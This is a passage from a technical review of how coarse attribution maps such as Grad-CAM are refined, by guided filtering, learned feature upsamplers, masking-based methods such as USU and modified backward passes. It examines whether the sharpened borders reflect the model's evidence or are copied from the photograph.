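Here $M$ is a smoothly enlarged map, the bars are averages over the window, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that limits how strongly the guide's edges carry over. The windows overlap, so the software averages $a$ and $b$ over all the windows that contain each pixel.

We apply the formula to the bilinear row in the table, using one window over all eight pixels, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the guide that turns bright after pixel 3. This gives $a = 0.44$ and $b = 0.225$, so the three dark pixels become 0.225 and the five bright ones 0.665. The map now has a sharp step at the guide's edge instead of a smooth ramp.

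The output is the guide multiplied by $a$ plus a constant, so everything else in the guide carries over too. A faint weave in the bright area that varies in brightness by 0.1 would appear in the map as a variation of about 0.04. The filter can even produce values that neither cell had. If pixel 8 contains a reflection twice as bright as its surroundings, the fit gives it 0.90, which is higher than the hotter cell's 0.8.

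*Unsharp Mask Guided Filtering* (2021) calls this kind of operation a "structure-transfer filter", and *Fast End-to-End Trainable Guided Filter* (2018) describes the aim as an output that preserves the edges and details of the high-resolution image. *Attention-based Image Upsampling* (2020) notes that neither the bilateral nor the guided filter has a way to handle structures that are in the guide but not in the input being enlarged.

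Some of this literature tests these filters on "saliency maps", which mark the objects that stand out in a picture and do not explain a classifier. These tests therefore don't support using the filters on attribution maps. *Joint Image Filtering with Deep Convolutional Networks* (2017), for example, computes saliency maps from photographs shrunk by a factor of ten, then enlarges them using the full photograph as the guide. Copying outlines from the photograph is sensible for this task because the goal is to recover an object's outline.

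### Learned feature upsamplers

Newer methods learn how to use the guide. They mostly enlarge the features of a vision encoder, a general-purpose network such as DINOv2 or CLIP that turns an image into a coarse grid of features, with several hundred numbers at each position.

For Grad-CAM, enlarging the features usually gets no more information from the model than enlarging the finished map. Before the ReLU, a Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps. If an upsampler mixes every feature map in the same way at a given pixel, and the class weights stay the same, then enlarging 2,048 feature maps and adding them up gives the same picture as adding them up first and enlarging the result. *From Tokens to Pixels* (Fromme, Markowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about linear classifiers. In either order, the upsampler has only 49 values per map to work with.

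*FeatUp* (Fu, Hamilton et al., 2024) started the current line of work with two upsamplers. The faster one is a stack of joint bilateral upsamplers in which a small network learns how to compare the guide's pixels. The slower one fits a small network to a single image, and that network takes a pixel's position and colour and outputs its features. Training for both runs the encoder on copies of the image that have been slightly shifted, cropped, zoomed or flipped. The upsampler's fine features, after the same change and a learned shrinking step, should match the encoder's output for each copy.

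The slower version is a partial exception to this argument because it runs the model again on each altered copy of the image. Shifting the image by a few pixels moves its contents relative to the grid of cells, so the extra runs supply measurements that a single coarse map lacks. But the network also receives the pixel colours, so a reader can't tell which edges came from the extra runs and which from the photograph. In use, the faster version runs the encoder only once and takes its fine detail from the photograph.

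*JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) computes the mixing weights by comparing the colour and texture at each pixel with a description of each cell that combines image and encoder features. In training, the upsampler learns to turn the encoder's features for a smaller copy of a photograph into its features for the original. It enlarges features at most fourfold in training, but often fourteenfold in use.

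AnyUp has a similar design but works with encoders it was not trained on. It is trained to match the encoder's output for a crop of the full-size photograph. Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that JAFAR sometimes borrowed from distant, unrelated parts of the image, so AnyUp mixes features only within a local window. Its training also penalises outputs that don't match the original features when shrunk back to their original size, which discourages the kind of contradiction in the two-cell example.

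A fourth upsampler, LoftUp, is trained using outlines from a separate segmentation model, which builds in the assumption that features change at object borders. Wimmer and colleagues found that LoftUp smooths too much within each object, which worsens its results on tasks such as estimating how surfaces are tilted.

Upsample Anything relies most heavily on the photograph. It has no training set. Instead, for each image, it shrinks the photograph to the size of the feature grid, searches for the mixing weights that best rebuild the original colours, and applies those weights to the features. The encoder has no influence on the weights. Seo and colleagues nevertheless argue that the weights implicitly capture geometry and meaning, since colour boundaries often coincide with boundaries between objects.

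Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2027) argue in *PixelUp* that methods guided by simple image features copy texture into the result, and that colour-based filters can merge different objects that look alike. They therefore add a second pretrained network, whose features help set the weights, while the encoder under study supplies only the values to be mixed. This probably gives cleaner object outlines, but it is a strange arrangement for an auditor, because the borders in a map of one model would come partly from what a different model recognises.

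In *AnchorUp*, Horikawa, Toida and colleagues (2026) keep ordinary interpolation and train a network only to correct it. Their training target has more detail than the coarse features, and they write that this detail "has to come from the image". Subtracting the interpolation from the output isolates the correction, which is nearly flat over backgrounds and concentrates on outlines, whiskers and fur.

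JAFAR, AnyUp and AnchorUp learn where an encoder's features usually change, since their training targets are those features at a finer scale. This isn't enough to interpret an attribution map, because the usual pattern may not hold for a particular image, and features can change without a change in the evidence for a class. For example, an encoder's features can differ sharply between a dog and a sofa even if a classifier built on them takes its evidence for "dog" from a food bowl.

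### Does mixing existing values invent anything?

Seo and colleagues defend joint bilateral upsampling by saying that it "does not hallucinate new values". Their own method has the same property. So does UPLiFT, by Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2026), which outputs weighted sums of existing features. When the weights are positive and sum to one, every output lies within the range of the input values.

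LiFT, an earlier upsampler, generates new features with a convolutional network and doubles the resolution with each pass. Walmer and colleagues note that repeated doubling can make the features drift from their original meaning. An upsampler that only mixes existing features can't cause this drift.

But the two-cell example satisfies the same condition. The guided rows contain only 0.2 and 0.8, the two values from the model, yet repainting the guide could move the border between them. Although mixing adds no new values, it determines where the values change, and those changes form the outlines in the map.

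Guidance can also hide evidence. Suppose a hot cell covers the tip of the dog's ear and a seam in the cushion behind it, and the classifier responded to the seam. If the centre of the cell lies on the ear, joint bilateral upsampling gives the high value to the ear-coloured pixels. The seam is similar in colour to the rest of the cushion, so it gets the low values of the cells there. The blurred map would have left the seam partly highlighted.

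### Why guidance suits segmentation

Segmentation software labels every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. Each object has a correct border, which people can draw by looking at the photograph. Labels usually change where colours change, so it makes sense to take the border from the guide.

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap by the area that either of them covers, and then averages over the classes. Horikawa and colleagues retrained several upsamplers and compared them across seven encoders on two standard collections, Pascal VOC (everyday objects) and Cityscapes (street scenes):

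| Upsampler | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 77.9 | 56.8 |
| FeatUp | 77.3 | 56.1 |
| JAFAR | 80.5 | 56.6 |
| AnyUp | 80.7 | 56.8 |
| AnchorUp (bilinear) | 81.1 | 60.8 |

Most of the guided methods are clearly ahead on Pascal VOC, but only AnchorUp is on Cityscapes. Couairon and colleagues had reported a gain of about two points for JAFAR on Cityscapes. But Seo and colleagues trained the final classifier for much longer and found every feature upsampler within 0.04 points of bilinear interpolation there, and gains of only one or two points on other datasets. Guidance helps segmentation, but with a strong encoder and a well-trained classifier it often helps less than the sharper pictures suggest.

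Seo and colleagues also ran a test closer to enlarging a coarse attribution map. They shrank reference depth maps, which record each pixel's distance from the camera, to 32 by 32 and enlarged them to 512 by 512 with a colour photograph as the guide. Guidance reduced the typical error from 0.231 to 0.209 on the Middlebury collection but increased it from 0.167 to 0.214 on NYUv2. They suggest that the NYUv2 reference maps are blurred, so sharp edges from the photograph made the result worse. A guide can add error when the map being enlarged doesn't change where the photograph does, and an attribution map has no full-size original to check the result against.

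### A colour chart with known borders

Fromme and colleagues show how large the benefit for borders can be. They used CARL, an encoder for hyperspectral images, which record dozens or hundreds of wavelengths per pixel instead of three colours. In medicine, such images can help locate the edge of a tumour. In their main set-up, CARL produces one list of features for each block of 50 by 50 camera pixels, and its standard software enlarges the resulting grid with bilinear interpolation.

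The researchers photographed a chart of 24 coloured patches on a dark frame and measured the patches' outlines to within a pixel. They enlarged CARL's features in several ways and assigned each pixel to the patch or frame with the most similar features. They scored each result by Boundary IoU, which measures overlap only in a narrow band along the borders.

| Method | Guide | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
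| Bilinear | None | 13.3% |
| Guided filter | Hyperspectral | 56.6% |
| AnyUp | Hyperspectral | 63.6% |
| Joint bilateral | Colour (RGB) | 62.8% |
| Joint bilateral | Hyperspectral | 67.2% |
| Raw spectra, without CARL | None | 63.2% |

Joint bilateral upsampling with the hyperspectral guide raised the score from 13% to 67%. The improvement appeared in all 24 patches and in a third recording that the researchers analysed later. With bilinear interpolation, the frame's features contaminated a patch up to about 38 pixels from its border. Guidance reduced this to 4 pixels. For drawing borders with CARL, this is a large gain for very little computing.

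The most important result for attribution is in the last row of the table, where Fromme and colleagues classified each pixel by its measured spectrum, without an encoder, and scored 63%. So nearly all of the accuracy at the borders was available from the image alone. A high score shows that the borders are in the right place on the chart, but it would be just as high if CARL had made no particular use of those borders, as long as its features for the interior of each patch were distinct.

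Other results in the study fit this reading. The researchers simulated 78 variations in which CARL received fewer wavelengths, different ones or wrong labels for them, while the guide stayed the same. Once they refitted the classifier to each variation, guidance still improved the score by 46 to 57 percentage points. That is good news for robustness, and it is what we would expect if the guide supplies the borders. On dark patches that look much like the frame in colour, on the other hand, switching from the colour guide to the hyperspectral one raised the score by up to 29 points. CARL's features were identical in both cases, so the border moved only because the guide changed. (Swapping the guide on purpose is a useful test for added structure, and a later section returns to it.)

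Fromme and colleagues acknowledge that the chart is also a favourable case, because its edges are sharp and mostly high in contrast. They tried the same methods on images of placentas and mouths, where nobody had measured the true borders. With the settings chosen on the chart, joint bilateral upsampling copied texture, reflections and noise from the guide. A looser setting kept the strong boundaries but made them wider. AnyUp copied skin texture when given a colour guide. The researchers caution that their pictures of these edges show where the features change, not whether a real tissue boundary is there.

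Even if the tissue boundary is real and the attribution map follows it perfectly, the model may not have used it. A model that detects tumours could have relied on a reflection near the middle of the tumour, or on a ruler at the side of the image. A surgeon can check the boundary's position without the model, but no measurement of the patient can establish what the model relied on, because that is a fact about the model's computation.

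### Guided upsampling on attribution maps

Two of the learned upsamplers have been tested directly on attribution maps. Both tests mainly use Average Drop, which compares the model's confidence on the full image with its confidence when only the highlighted parts are visible. A small drop is supposed to mean that the map highlights the parts that mattered to the model.

Fu and colleagues enlarged a vision encoder's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 for 2,000 photographs, then used them to compute class activation maps, a relative of Grad-CAM. Average Drop, where lower is better, was 10.2 with bilinear interpolation, 9.8 with the fast version of FeatUp and 8.8 with the slow version. The fast version, which gets its detail from the photograph alone, barely improved on interpolation. The slow version, which also learns from extra runs of the model, did better, but the comparison can't show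 that the extra runs were the reason.

Couairon and colleagues report a more impressive result for Grad-CAM, which they describe as "significantly more faithful explanations". Their main score rises from 61.7 with bilinear interpolation to 73.3 with JAFAR. The score is the harmonic mean of Average Drop, complexity (how much of the image the map highlights; less is better) and coherency (whether the map stays the same after the rest of the image is hidden).

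| | Bilinear | JAFAR | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 19.0 | 17.4 | 8.5 |
| Coherency (higher is better) | 88.8 | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 59.9 | 44.1 | 69.6 |
| Combined score (higher is better) | 61.7 | 73.3 | 55.4 |

JAFAR's improvement comes almost entirely from the complexity part of the score. If its maps had the same complexity as the bilinear ones and nothing else changed, its combined score would be about 62.5. SAPA, an older upsampler that learns its weights for a particular task, does much better than JAFAR on both parts that involve running the model on a masked image, but its combined score is lower than bilinear interpolation's because its maps highlight more of the image. A sharper map covers less area whether or not its edges are in the right place, so added structure can improve the complexity score even when it is misplaced.

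JAFAR does better than bilinear interpolation on two measures outside the combined score. Hiding the parts of the image that the map didn't highlight increased the model's confidence in 30.9% of cases with JAFAR and 18.5% with bilinear interpolation, and the average gain was larger (6.5 against 3.4). These measures depend on the model's output, so they deserve more weight than the complexity score. But a guided map has an unfair advantage on any test of this kind. In a photo of a dog, it tends to follow the dog's outline, so the masked image contains a whole dog, neatly cut out, which a classifier may recognise easily even if it had relied on just the ears.

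## Can a refined map be made to follow the model?

A guide image sharpens an attribution map with edges from the photograph. Researchers have also looked for fine detail in the network's earlier layers, which have finer grids than the last layer, and by running the model again on altered copies of the image. Neither method guarantees that an edge in the finished map reflects something the model used.

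### Detail from earlier layers

In VGG16, a version of the VGG classifier, the feature maps shrink from 224 by 224 cells in the first layers to 14 by 14 in the last ones. Grad-CAM can use any of these layers, so the simplest way to get a sharper map is to apply it earlier. This works badly. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, computed maps for 2,000 photographs at three depths of VGG16. They kept the half of each image that the map ranked highest, blurred the rest and measured Average Drop (lower is better):

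| Method | 14 by 14 | 28 by 28 | 56 by 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) explains why Grad-CAM fails at early layers. The closer a layer is to the input, the less its features have to do with any particular class. In a photo of a dog on a sofa, an early feature map that responds to edges will respond to both the dog and the sofa. The gradient can still differ between them, because an edge on the dog may raise the "dog" score when an edge on the sofa doesn't. But Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole feature map, which removes the difference.

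LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, skips the averaging. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies each cell by its own gradient, but it first sets negative gradients to zero:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)\, A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM then combines the maps from several layers. This is an improvement because a cell now gets colour only if the score responds to that cell. However, gradients become noisier towards the input, and LayerCAM's Average Drop also rises with each step in the table. Jiang and colleagues judged their maps by how well the maps located and outlined objects. Rebuffi and colleagues, who found that averaging maps from all layers beats the best single layer, also scored localisation. A map can do well on such tests by following the object, even if the model relied on something else.

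Poly-CAM, by Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), starts from the last layer's map and works backwards. At each step it enlarges the current map to the grid of the layer before, then multiplies it by that layer's activity:

$$P_l = \frac{C_l}{\text{local mean of } C_l} \odot \big(\text{enlarged } P_{l+1}\big)$$

Here $C_l$ is a weighted sum of the feature maps in layer $l$. To set the weights, the software uses each feature map as a mask on the photograph and measures how the class probability changes.

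Suppose a cell of the late map holds 0.6 and covers four cells of the earlier layer, whose activities are 3, 1, 0 and 0. Dividing each activity by their mean, which is 1, and multiplying by 0.6 gives refined values of 1.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, which still average 0.6 (ignoring the smoothing between neighbouring cells). The late layer sets this average, and the early layer determines how the values vary around it, which is the null-space component. Without the division by the local mean, the maps shrink to high-contrast features such as eyes and beaks.

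The early layer therefore serves as a guide image. It's a better guide than the photograph because the network has at least detected everything in it. But each weight applies to a whole feature map, not to particular places within it, so strong activity along the ear's outline shows that the network detected the outline, but not that the later layers used it to predict "dog".

The scores suggest that the finest detail adds very little evidence. Englebert and colleagues add pixels to a blurred image in the order the map ranks them, then remove them from the original image in the same order. The score is the average class probability during insertion minus the average during removal, so higher is better. On VGG16, the last layer's map alone scores 0.42. Adding one earlier layer refines the map to 28 by 28 cells and raises the score to 0.45. Adding three more refines it to 224 by 224 cells,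 64 times as many, and raises the score to 0.46. On ResNet50, full refinement raises the score from 0.33 to 0.39, but a single unrefined map of 14 by 14 cells from the second-to-last stage also scores 0.39.

FG-Grad-CAM, the method of Qiu and colleagues in the table, follows the network's connections more closely. It divides each late cell's importance among the earlier cells that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed through positive weights. (Ignoring the negative weights changes the backward pass, which can cause problems that the next section covers.) Its Average Drop barely changes as the grid gets finer, while Grad-CAM's gets much worse. But having sixteen times as many cells didn't improve the score either. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect finer evidence, or there may be little of it to find.

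A coarse map is sometimes enough to reveal a problem. Englebert and colleagues show one for a network trained to find fractures in X-rays. The colour falls on the plaster cast instead of the bone, and readers can see this without a precise outline of the cast.

Maps from late layers can also fail to distinguish between classes. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) compared the top 5% of pixels in maps for a model's first and second choice of class on the same image. For most of the five popular methods it tested, including Grad-CAM, the two maps were nearly the same, even when the classes had little in common. The test is harsh on coarse maps, because 5% of a 224 by 224 image is only about two and a half cells of a 7 by 7 grid. Still, if the highlighted region doesn't move when the class changes, refining its edges won't make it evidence for one class over the other.

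### Larger copies of the image

CAMERAS, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), uses only the last convolutional layer in its main experiments, although it is sometimes listed with the multi-layer methods. It gets a finer grid by enlarging the photograph. ResNet50 has one final cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, so an image 1,000 pixels wide and high gives about 31 by 31 cells instead of 7 by 7. CAMERAS runs the model on copies of increasing size and drops any copy that changes the predicted class. It enlarges the feature maps and gradients from the remaining copies to 224 by 224 with bilinear interpolation, averages each over the copies, and multiplies the two averages.

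These are new measurements of the model, made without using the photograph as a guide, but they describe the model's response to a bigger dog. Each cell now covers a smaller part of the animal, and features that responded to a whole head may respond to something else. Requiring the same predicted class doesn't ensure that the model used the same evidence.

Jalwana and colleagues tested CAMERAS with the pointing game, which counts how often a map's hottest pixel lies on the labelled object. Because the test checks only one pixel per map, it provides no evidence about outlines. With ResNet50 on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, CAMERAS scored 69.9% and Grad-CAM scored 57.3%. With VGG16 on Pascal VOC, the two were about level at 86.2% and 86.6%, while always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%.

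### Cutting the image into pieces

Other methods divide the photograph into segments and give each one a single value. SLIC, a standard segmentation method, groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. XRAI uses several overlapping sets of segments, widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges, and scores it with integrated gradients. SWAG, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, uses about 300 segments and gives each the average of its guided backpropagation values.

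The cuts normally come from the photograph's colours, so the borders in the map do too. Hartley and colleagues tried making the cuts from the model's gradients, with or without the colours. They then deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the model's confidence (lower is better). On ResNet50, colour segments scored 0.119, segments from both sources 0.109 and gradient segments 0.095. Guided backpropagation without segments did best, at 0.074. When they retrained the network after each round of deletion, however, all three kinds of segment beat the unsegmented version, and gradient segments did slightly worse than the other two.

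They also kept the colour segments and changed the values inside them. On ResNet50, the model's plain gradients scored 0.190, and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector, scored 0.188. So a segmented map can do as well on this test with no information from the model as with its gradients, though on VGG16 the gradients did better, 0.134 against 0.154.

### Universal Semantic-Aware Upsampling

The most ambitious segment method is Universal Semantic-Aware Upsampling, or USU, by Buono and colleagues. It starts from a coarse map and treats each cell's total as a fixed amount to share out among the cell's pixels. A segmenter divides the photograph into candidate pieces. The software hides each piece in turn, fills the gap, runs the model and turns the change in output into a score between 0 and 1. Buono and colleagues set four requirements for sharing out the totals:

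- The pixels of a cell must add up to the cell's original total.
- In a cell whose total isn't negative, a pixel in a higher-scoring segment must get at least as much as one in a lower-scoring segment.
- A given gap between two scores must have the same effect anywhere on the scale.
- A pixel's value may depend only on the total and the segment scores of its own cell.

Their formula meets all four:

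$$\hat M(p) = T_k\,\frac{e^{s(p)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{q \in k} e^{s(q)/\varepsilon}}$$

$T_k$ is the total of the cell $k$ containing pixel $p$, and $s(p)$ is the score of the segment containing $p$. The temperature $\varepsilon$ controls how strongly the scores affect the result.

Suppose a cell of four pixels has a total of 2. Two pixels belong to the ear, which scored 0.8, and two to the cushion, which scored 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used in the shape experiments below, each ear pixel gets 0.88 and each cushion pixel 0.12. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, they get 0.60 and 0.40. The user picks $\varepsilon$, so the map's contrast within a cell isn't a measurement of the model.

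Buono and colleagues prove that ordinary interpolation breaks the first, second and fourth requirements. The first and fourth failures are the leakage between cells described earlier. The second is less surprising, because interpolation does not take segment scores as input.

They also argue that their formula is the only one possible, assuming that doubling a cell's total doubles every pixel in it. The formula is a reasonable choice, but their requirements also allow others. The first, second and fourth requirements are supposed to force the ratio form, and the third then to force the exponential. The plain block map already meets those three as written, since "at least as much" allows equal values. The proof also uses the fourth requirement to show that the ratio between two pixels can't depend on any other score in the cell. But that requirement lets a pixel depend on every score in its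 cell, so it also allows a rule that sharpens the contrast whenever the cell's top score is high.

### Where the borders come from

Buono and colleagues write that boundaries "must emerge from the model's own reasoning". Their procedure starts with large segments and switches to smaller ones where neighbouring scores differ, so the model's output determines which candidate borders appear in the map. This is a clear advance on joint bilateral upsampling, where an edge in the guide can shift a border without any test of whether the model responds to that edge. In USU, two segments in the same cell with the same score get the same colour, however different they look.

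But all the candidate borders come from the segmenter's analysis of the photograph, so the model can't add one. If the classifier relied on just the tip of the ear and the segmenter outlines only the whole ear, the whole ear gets one score. The search for score differences also misses straight horizontal and vertical borders, because the small grid of weights it uses adds up to zero along them. It therefore detects a square segment only at the corners.

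### The shape experiment

To check USU against a known answer, Buono and colleagues generated 2,000 grey images, each with a circle, triangle or square in the middle, and trained small networks to name the shape. During training they added a penalty on gradients outside the shape:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.1 \sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{shape}} |g(p)|^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error and $g(p)$ is the gradient at pixel $p$. They then enlarged coarse maps and measured the overlap with the true shape as intersection over union. The results for the convolutional network were:

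| Method | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Block map | 0.75 |
| Bilinear | 0.79 |
| Bicubic | 0.82 |
| USU | 0.86 |
| USU with the true segments | 0.96 |

The hottest pixel also fell inside the shape every time with USU, compared with 78% of the time with bilinear interpolation.

The penalty makes the score insensitive to small changes in the background, but it doesn't make the network use the whole shape, as a perfect overlap would require. Corners alone are enough to tell a triangle from a square, and the middle of a plain grey circle looks like the middle of a plain grey square. Suppose a network relied only on a band 10 pixels wide just inside the rim of a circle with a radius of 50 pixels. The band is 36% of the circle's area, so a perfectly accurate map of that network would score 0.36, while a map that filled in the whole circle would score 1.

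The experiment is therefore mainly a test of segmentation. The jump from 0.86 to 0.96 fits this reading, since the only change was to supply the correct outlines. The block map ranks last even though it conserves every cell's total exactly, so conservation can't explain USU's lead.

### What produces the infidelity gain

On ordinary photographs, the main measure is infidelity. It treats the map as a set of predictions about the model. If a random change $I$ is subtracted from the image, the map predicts that the class score will fall by the sum of each pixel's change times its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

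$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_p I_p\,\hat M(p) - \big(S_c(x) - S_c(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

Buono and colleagues report that USU reduces infidelity by "one to four orders of magnitude" compared with bilinear interpolation, across three image collections and three models. The table gives their figures for Grad-CAM with VGG16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Lower is better in every column. Pixel flipping is a deletion test like the one for SWAG.

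| Method | Error in a cell's total | Infidelity (millions) | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block map | 0 by construction | 7.15 | 0.62 |
| Bilinear | 0.123 | 6.91 | 0.60 |
| Bicubic | 0.865 | 7.82 | 0.61 |
| Lanczos | 0.021 | 8.14 | 0.62 |
| USU | below 0.000001 | 0.11 or 0.13 | 0.27 |

The other rows don't support Buono and colleagues' claim that the gain comes from conservation. The block map conserves totals perfectly but does slightly worse than bilinear interpolation. Lanczos, another interpolation formula, preserves totals almost six times better than bilinear but has the worst infidelity. USU is the only method that uses the extra set of model runs with pieces of the image hidden.

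The size of the infidelity gain is hard to interpret, though. A value of 6.9 million means the predictions were typically off by about 2,600, while USU's were off by about 350. VGG16's class scores are usually in the tens, so nearly all of this error must come from the scale of the maps. A blank map, which predicts no change, would probably beat every method in the table. Concentrating the same total on fewer pixels should also raise infidelity, but it fell about fiftyfold, so the evaluation probably rescaled the maps first. Dividing each map by its highest value, a common step, would shrink most of a sharply peaked map and lower its infidelity.

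Pixel flipping is better evidence because it uses only the order of the pixels, which rescaling can't change. USU's pixel-flipping score is less than half of bilinear's. The test favours USU, because USU ranks segments by what happens when they are hidden and is then scored by hiding pixels in that order. Even so, the result suggests that masking found regions the coarse map had missed.

A map that coloured each segment by its masking score, without using Grad-CAM, would show how much the coarse Grad-CAM map contributes. The paper's tables don't include one, but a variant called USU-IWMR is similar. In its published formula, each cell's share depends on the cell's size and the highest score among the segments touching it, so the Grad-CAM values matter only through their total. The variant's overlap on the shapes is 0.89, better than standard USU, and its infidelity is similar. But the paper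 also reports that USU-IWMR changes cell totals by only 0.0004 on average, which this formula would not normally produce, so the software may work differently.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent elsewhere. The main table and the appendix swap the infidelity figures of USU and USU-IWMR in five of the nine combinations of model and image collection, including all three on ImageNet, which is why USU has two values above. Another table, which compares seven attribution methods, uses a different scale. It lists an average of 1,384 for bilinear Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where the main table's figures average about 91 million. On bird photographs with ResNet50, the gain is 5.6-fold, less than one order of magnitude. USU scores better than interpolation in all of these tables, but they don't establish which version is better or by how much.

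### What masking adds

Hiding a segment and running the model again tests whether the output responds to that region, and a segment can be much smaller than a cell. In the earlier example of the ear and the cushion seam, joint bilateral upsampling coloured the ear although the classifier had responded to the seam. With USU, hiding the ear would barely change the score for "dog" and hiding the cushion would lower it, so the colour would cover all of the cushion within that cell, unless the segmenter had separated the seam.

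Masking has limits too. If either ear is enough for the model to recognise a dog, hiding one at a time barely changes the output, so both get low scores. The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden segment, and each segment requires another run of the model.

An auditor can use the masking scores without the rest of USU. Colouring each segment by how much the output changes when it is masked avoids having to choose $\varepsilon$ and keeps the scores in the units of the model's output. Repeating the measurement with a different segmenter, or with plain squares, helps show where the structure in the map comes from. If the cushion still matters under every segmentation, that is evidence about the model. If a border moves when the segmentation changes, it came from the segmenter.

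## Why do some backward passes redraw the input image?

Testing an image by masking is slow because every segment needs its own run of the model. A single backward pass gives a value for every pixel, but plain gradient maps often look like noise, so researchers have changed the rules of the backward pass to get cleaner maps. Some of these modified passes produce sharp outlines of the photograph without a guide image, even when the network's weights are random.

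### Three rules for a ReLU

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation to study individual units in a network. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they built classifiers without pooling layers and wanted to see which parts of an image activated the higher units. The existing tool, Zeiler and Fergus's DeconvNet, runs a network in reverse from one unit down to the pixels. It failed to produce recognisable pictures for the new network's higher layers, so Springenberg and colleagues combined it with the ordinary gradient.

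The three methods differ only in how they treat a ReLU. In the forward pass, the ReLU receives a number $y$. In the backward pass, a signal $R$ arrives from the layer above, and the method either passes it on or replaces it with zero:

| Method | Passes $R$ on if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $y > 0$ | 5, 0, −2, 0 |
| DeconvNet | $R > 0$ | 5, 4, 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

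The example column uses four ReLUs that receive 2, −1, 3 and −4 in the forward pass and 5, 4, −2 and −3 in the backward pass.

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals, which come from units that lower the score, to leave only the supporting evidence. But it removes them at every ReLU instead of computing the full gradient and then hiding its negative values, so it can also remove supporting evidence. Suppose a unit lowers the score for "dog", and a bright pixel reduces that unit's activation. The pixel supports "dog", but guided backpropagation drops the path as soon as the signal turns negative. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that DeconvNet and their own method do not compute "a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

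The resulting pictures are much sharper than plain gradient maps, and some researchers still treat this as a strength. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), credits guided backpropagation with "higher interpretability quality". Sarpong and Commey are more critical, because randomising the weights changes the maps little (the next section covers these tests).

### Eight filters and one patch

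A very small network shows where the sharpness comes from. Its input is a patch of two pixels with values (3, 1), and it has eight filters:

$$(1,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,1),\ (1,-1),\ (-1,0),\ (0,-1),\ (-1,-1),\ (-1,1)$$

On this patch, the first four filters give 3, 1, 4 and 2, so they pass the ReLU. The ReLU blocks the last four because their outputs are negative. Adding up the four active filters gives (3, 1), which is the patch.

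The exact match is a coincidence, since the patch (3, 2) would activate the same four filters and also give (3, 1). But the sum points roughly towards the patch because a filter is active only if it points within 90 degrees of the patch's direction. Where the filters are spread evenly in all directions, the sideways parts of the active ones cancel, and more filters make the match closer.

Now suppose the network has two classes, A and B. Class A gives a weight of +1 to the filters (1, 0), (1, 1) and their opposites, and −1 to the other four. Class B has the reverse weights. The score for A is 3 + 4 − 1 − 2 = 4, and the score for B is −4. The patch is evidence for A and against B. The three methods give these maps:

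| Method | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| DeconvNet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

One class gained from the patch and the other lost, so the plain gradient correctly has opposite signs for the two classes. Both guided maps still look like the patch, with a brighter first pixel. Guided backpropagation keeps only active filters with positive class weights. Every active filter points towards the patch, so any selection of them does too. DeconvNet also includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch and cancel the others here.

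### The image-recovery theorem

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove a general version of this result. Their network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of class weights. It cuts the image into overlapping patches $y_j$ and applies $N$ filters $w_i$ to each. The score for a class is

$$S = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

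where $V_{ij}$ is the class weight for filter $i$ at patch $j$. All the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, so the network has learned nothing. At patch $j$, guided backpropagation draws

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the filter is active and 0 if not.

With many filters, this sum is close to $N$ times its average term. The class weights are independent of the filters, so that average is the product of two averages, one over the class weights and one over the filters.

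The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4c$. It is positive because guided backpropagation has removed the negative weights.

For the filters, we split each $w_i$ into a part along the direction of the patch and a part at right angles to it. Whether the filter is active depends only on the first part. The second part is equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero. The part along the patch is positive whenever the filter is active and counts as zero otherwise, which gives an average of $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$ again. So

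$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

Multiplying the two averages gives $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\, y_j/\lVert y_j\rVert$, which is the patch scaled to a fixed length. Putting all the patches back in their places redraws the image, regardless of the class.

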